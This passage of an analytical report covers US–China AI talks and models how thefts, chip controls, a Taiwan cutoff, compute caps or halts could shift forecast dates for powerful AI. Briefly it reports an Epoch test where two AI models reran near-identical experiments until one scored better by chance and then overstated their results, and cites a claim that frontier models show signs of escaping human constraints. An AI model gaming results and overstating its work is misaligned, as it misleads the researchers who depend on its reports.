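### What is promised and what is binding

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Joint political statement, 2024 | Both |
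| Regular AI dialogue | Promised; one session in September | Both |
| Channel for AI incidents | Promised; details unknown | Both |
| Exchange of testing methods | Expected | United States (Bessent) |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in principle; undefined | United States (Trump) |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed, but without a published text | United States (Bessent) |
| AI always under human control | A call by Xi | China |

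None of these is a treaty. Either government could drop any of them without breaking a law, and none comes with inspections or penalties.

Nothing in the table limits training runs, computing power or research. The understanding on military decisions concerns how armies use AI. An exchange of testing methods could eventually lead to common rules that delay some releases, but Bessent spoke only of exchanging the methods. The agreements the two governments have tried so far are much milder than the proposed caps and halts.

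### China's stated position

China has called for international AI rules for several years. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi had already asked developers to always keep AI under human control, so his words in Shenzhen were not a new concession. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai.

China wants all countries to take part in making the rules for AI. At the United Nations in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for equal participation, equal decision-making and the right of every country to develop AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). He also praised the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel on AI (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). This is close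 to what Kratsios rejects. The White House accepts talks with Beijing only as long as they don't support a global system, which is what China would like them to do.

A right to develop AI is also hard to reconcile with a cap on training. A country that started late could object that a cap would lock in American companies' lead. China could make the same objection to any cap that didn't come with looser export controls.

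At home, China has no general AI law and regulates AI through separate rules. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots to the public have had to pass a government security review, which covers political content as well as safety. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng. If those standards covered training, officials might gain the power to hold back a dangerous model before it was finished.

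The strongest Chinese warning came the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

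### Does Beijing mean it?

The Qiushi essay is fairly good evidence that some people in the Party take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The journal's main readers are Chinese officials, so it would be an odd place for a message meant only to impress foreigners. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA, quoted by Forlini, thinks Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models.

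CSIS, a Washington think tank, took a more cynical view of Xi's diplomacy in May, seeing it as an attempt to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls (*Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, 2026). CSIS was judging the whole relationship, but AI talks could serve the same purpose. George Chen of The Asia Group told Forlini that Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and will follow his own agenda.

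These readings are compatible, because a government can fear uncontrolled AI and still want to catch up, much as Dario Amodei fears it and wants the U.S. to stay ahead. Chinese officials also have a reason to distrust warnings from American companies. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong, whom Forlini interviewed, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hang on to a vanishing lead.

China's treatment of its own companies would be better evidence than its officials' writing. So far it has let those companies keep publishing the weights of their best models, which nobody can withdraw once others have copied them. If the Party acted on the Qiushi essay, it might restrict those releases or report an accident at a Chinese laboratory through the new channel, either of which would require a real sacrifice.

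Trump has said repeatedly that he won't accept strong limits on AI, so even if China sincerely wanted a slowdown, it would have no partner in Washington at present.

### A first step or a substitute?

Most specialists who welcome the dialogue value it as a way to prevent crises. Three researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology argue for regular talks before anything goes wrong (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). Xiao, of Tsinghua University, thinks practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. The analysts CBS News cites value the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Specialists asked by Stanford's DigiChina project after the May summit were more cautious and wrote of the new channels' "uncertain promise" (*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

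The talks could make limits easier to negotiate later, even if nobody intends that now. Triolo says the two countries don't yet agree on what role governments should have, or on which models to test and how. They would have to settle those questions before they could negotiate limits. Officials who had compared test results for a year would also find it easier to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

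But the dialogue could become a substitute for binding limits, because it lets both leaders show they are doing something about AI while their companies continue at full speed. Kratsios's condition is one sign of this, since he would probably see any binding limit with international inspectors as global governance.

The Cold War offers some support for both views. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, though they had been negotiating the ban for years. They didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and in those nine years the Soviet Union went from about 100 land-based ones to about 1,500. If limits on AI also came nine years after the incident channel, they would arrive in 2035, later than the date most of the fast forecasts give for superintelligence.

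Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to discuss the unfinished tariff cuts and the trade truce. An agreement on AI is less likely there because the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern the technology at all, according to Stan.

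## How far could each event move the forecast dates?

Stealing an AI model or tightening chip controls would probably move China's dates by a few months and U.S. dates hardly at all. A long loss of Taiwanese chips, a strict cap on training compute or a halt could delay the first arrival of powerful AI by a year or more. These estimates come from a simple model, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, which assumes that a capability arrives once effective compute reaches a fixed level.

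### Turning a shortage into a delay

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI figure in *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025). *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these two trends multiply effective compute by about 13.5 a year.

Because this growth is exponential, the delay caused by a compute shortage is a ratio of logarithms. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods needs ln 10 ÷ ln 13.5 = 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months, to reach the leader's present level. If physical compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow to ln 3 ÷ ln 13.5, or 42%, of its former pace, and two years of progress would take about 4.7 years.

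The delay depends on how far away the milestone is. Freezing compute would delay a milestone two years away by 2.7 years, and one six months away by about eight months.

### The latest growth rates

Physical compute now seems to be growing more slowly than 4.5-fold a year. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Epoch AI's January estimate had implied 3.3-fold a year. The largest training runs can outgrow total capacity only temporarily, if companies give them a bigger share of their chips or run them for longer.

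The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or roughly a three- to fourfold gain a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess also includes gains from better training data and from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

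| Yearly growth: compute, algorithms | Time to make up a tenfold compute deficit | Pace if compute is frozen | Time for two years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5×, 3× | 10.6 months | 42% | 4.7 years |
| 2.6×, 3× | 13.5 months | 53% | 3.7 years |
| 2.6×, 10× | 8.5 months | 71% | 2.8 years |
| 2.6×, 2× | 16.8 months | 42% | 4.8 years |
| 2.6×, 50× | 5.7 months | 80% | 2.5 years |

A chip shortage matters less when algorithms improve faster. Given the latest figure for compute and Epoch's range for algorithms, a freeze would delay a milestone two years away by six months to nearly three years.

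The gap between the United States and China is a rough check on the model. Stewart reports that 72% of the AI compute sold worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. At the rates in the first three rows, that 7.2-fold deficit gives a lag of 7 to 11.5 months. The measured lag is somewhat shorter, at 4 to 8 months, probably because Chinese companies distill American models and rent chips counted as other countries' imports.

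A follower can also move faster than a leader because it knows what is possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a new model in under seven months without buying more chips. The rate is not a forecast of the leader's progress, because the leader has no one to copy.

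### Algorithmic progress needs compute too

The model treats chips and algorithms as independent, which is probably its worst simplification. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some ideas work well only in large training runs. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Much of the remaining gain depends on the size of the training run.

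For example, in one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A method like that yields larger gains as training runs grow, so its gains would stop increasing if the runs stopped growing.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress at a fixed small scale by training models with combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year while training runs grow, but only 1.9-fold once the runs stop growing, freezing compute would slow progress to ln 1.9 ÷ ln 13.5, or about a quarter, of its former pace. Two years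 of progress would then take about eight. Companies' secret methods may well do better than public ones, so eight years is a pessimistic estimate.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expects a smaller effect. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he argues that AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. Their training runs don't grow much in that time, so most of the gain they measure would have happened at a fixed scale. His reply is reasonable but relies on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

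### Has AI already changed the pace?

AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR examined Anthropic in November and estimated that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment, which attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck that would stop it. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, although compute could still become a bottleneck later.

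OpenAI's figures are even more dramatic. On 22 November, its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In nine months at the new rate, the loss falls by more than it would in five years at the old one.

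Putting a sevenfold acceleration into the model would be a mistake, because loss doesn't capture a large part of AI progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable. The old rate was therefore unusually slow, which makes the acceleration look larger.

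*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a more mundane possible explanation for the jump, which is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused compute. If so, the fast decline may not last. METR has since proposed that broader measures of capability show no matching break because models differ in how well they use additional output (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

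The Anthropic figures may also have an ordinary explanation, which is that Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. In a November 2026 comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025.

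Epoch AI's October test also suggests that AI can't yet do research on its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method, and compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slow speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both write-ups overstated the results. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method still didn't fully match it.

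These findings are compatible with METR's, because AI can save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments even if it has few good ideas of its own. Epoch's test also covers only one invention and models that are no longer the best. A doubling at Anthropic is plausible, but how much of it is due to AI is uncertain.

Suppose AI sped up algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold a year. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold compute deficit would take seven and a half months to make up instead of ten and a half. But automated researchers run on chips, so a country with fewer chips would have fewer automated researchers. If China's algorithms still improved only threefold a year while U.S. algorithms improved ninefold, China would fall behind by another three and a half months every year.

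### The effect of each event

The table assumes that an American company would otherwise reach a milestone in two years and a Chinese company six months later. The ranges, which don't cover every possible outcome, use the first three pairs of growth rates. The range for a freeze also includes the pessimistic figure of a quarter of the former pace.

| Event | First arrival | China's arrival | Main assumption |
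|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | 0 to 3 months later | 0 to 6 months earlier | New security slows American research by up to 10% |
| Tighter chip controls | Up to a week earlier | 3 to 8 months later | China has a quarter to half of the compute it would have had |
| No Taiwanese chips for one year | 4 to 9 months later | 3 to 8 months later | Growth then returns to its old rate |
| No Taiwanese chips for three years | 10 months to 2.3 years later | 7 months to 1.9 years later | The same |
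| Cap at the size of today's largest runs | 10 months to 6 years later | The same, or less if it copies | Both countries comply; algorithms keep improving |
| Full halt for five years | 2 to 5 years later | The same | Both comply; the low figure allows chip stocks to keep growing |

**Weight theft.** A theft just before the milestone could save China nearly the whole six months. If the theft came two years earlier, China would still have to train its next models with fewer chips, so most of the gain would disappear unless the stolen model sped up China's research or China stole again. Theft could delay the first arrival only through the victim's response, and if that response slowed the victim by 10% for the full two years, the delay would be 2.7 months.

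**Chip controls.** Halving China's compute delays China by two and a half to four months, and quartering it delays China by twice as long. Chips already in China would stay there, so the shortage would take time to develop. If American companies bought enough of the extra supply to increase their own stock by 5%, they would reach the milestone only about a week sooner.

**Taiwan.** At the original growth rates, the American company would make 1.3 years' worth of progress during a three-year cutoff of chip deliveries. It would reach the milestone 3.7 years from now. China would lose its imports too, but Huawei could keep adding chips. Assuming the rough chip stocks used earlier for a blockade, and that Huawei doubles its output every year, the Chinese company would reach the milestone only about a month after the American one. A long cutoff is the only event here that would both delay powerful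 AI a lot and nearly eliminate the American lead.

The effect of a **compute cap** depends mainly on its level. If the cap were a tenth of the compute used in today's largest training runs, algorithmic progress would take about two years to restore today's capabilities if efficiency improved threefold a year, or one year if it improved tenfold. Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter cap and would also ban much of the algorithmic research.

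Companies could shorten the delay by having existing models look for better algorithms. Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, much faster than raw compute.

Pachocki proposes limits based on loss instead. Better algorithms can't get around a loss limit, because loss is measured on the trained model and not on the compute. But Anthropic's chief science officer warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods.

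**A full halt** delays AI by at most its own length plus the time needed to restart. The delay could be shorter because physical compute accounts for 58% of progress in the original model. If factories kept making chips at the usual rate during a five-year halt, companies could recover up to 2.9 of the five years soon after it ended. To cause a lasting delay, an agreement therefore has to limit chip production as well as training.

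### Why a median can hide a long halt

A forecaster can take a long halt seriously and still publish almost the same median date. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a halt that outlasts the whole range of the original forecast. Until that halt ends, AI can arrive only in the other 80% of cases. For the overall probability of arrival to reach 50%, the probability in the original forecast must reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. The median therefore moves from the 50th to the 62.5th percentile of the original forecast.

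Suppose the original median is two years from now, with an 80% chance that AI arrives between one and four years from now, and the usual long tail of late dates (a lognormal distribution). The halt then changes the forecast as follows:

| | No halt | 20% chance of a 10-year halt | 20% chance of a 50-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Mean | 2.3 years | 4.3 years | 12.3 years |
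| 90th percentile | 4 years | 12 years | 52 years |

The mean moves by a fifth of the halt's length, while the median moves by less than five months in both cases. The most likely date, which is roughly what *AI 2027* shows, wouldn't move. A forecast's late dates are therefore a better sign than its median of whether the forecaster has considered a halt.

The median becomes much more sensitive to the chance of a halt as that chance rises. At a 40% chance, the median moves to the 83rd percentile, or 3.4 years in this example. Above 50%, it jumps to some time after the halt. Two people who otherwise agree but put the chance of a halt at 45% and 55% could therefore publish medians a decade apart.

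A halt also has to start before the milestone is reached to delay it. If AI arrives very quickly, governments may not have time to agree on a halt. But fast progress might also frighten them into an agreement. The calculation above doesn't account for either possibility.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

In the most important recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

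The main reason for the change in the forecast was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the forecasters take to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their methods still give dates more than a year apart. The AI Futures model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match this speedup, while a simple extrapolation of how much AI helps researchers gives mid-2028. METR's assessment and its interpretation therefore matter more to the American date than a theft or new chip controls would. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, much of the change in the forecast was premature.

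METR's *Notes* lists a slower forecast, Thomas Kwa's simple model from February 2026, which put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032. It predates most of this year's evidence. Choosing that date over 2027 also changes how much the events matter, because even a gradual chip shortage has time to build up over five years. If only one year remains, companies could do much of the work on chips they already own.

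The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July, describes an agreement in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so it doesn't show how likely such an agreement is. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, one of the project's researchers, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Companies in several countries would keep scaling, slowly and under verification.

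The ten-year delay is longer than any delay from a cap at today's level in the simple model. A deal that achieved it would probably have to restrict algorithms, chips and automated research as well as the size of training runs. In contrast, the unilateral slowdown in *AI 2027* takes four months, and Lifland estimates a few months at most for the waiting periods that Amodei proposes.

### When one event leads to another

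Adding up the effects in the table can be misleading, because governments and companies respond to each event. A theft might lead the United States to tighten chip controls and the laboratories to improve their security. Suppose the theft moves China's arrival from month 30 to month 26. Tighter controls that halve China's compute then push it back to about month 29, and the new security delays the American company from month 24 to almost month 27.

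In this example, China reaches powerful AI only a month sooner than it would have without the theft. But the American lead falls from six months to two and a half, and powerful AI first arrives nearly three months later. The response causes all of that delay and restores only about half a month of the lead, since the theft alone would have cut the lead to two months.

Other combinations could have larger effects. Chip controls might lead China to withhold more minerals. They could also make a blockade of Taiwan less damaging to China by reducing its dependence on TSMC. A blockade might make an agreement impossible, or it might persuade both governments to negotiate a cap while neither could expand its training runs much anyway. The delays would then overlap, so a three-year halt during a three-year blockade would delay AI by about three years, not six.

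A cap would also make stolen methods more valuable. While physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a method that makes training 1.5 times as efficient saves about two months. If a cap froze physical compute, the same method would save ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3 = 0.37 years, or more than four months. Governments that agreed to limit training would therefore have more reason to spy on each other's researchers, and laboratories would have more reason to hide their methods from inspectors.
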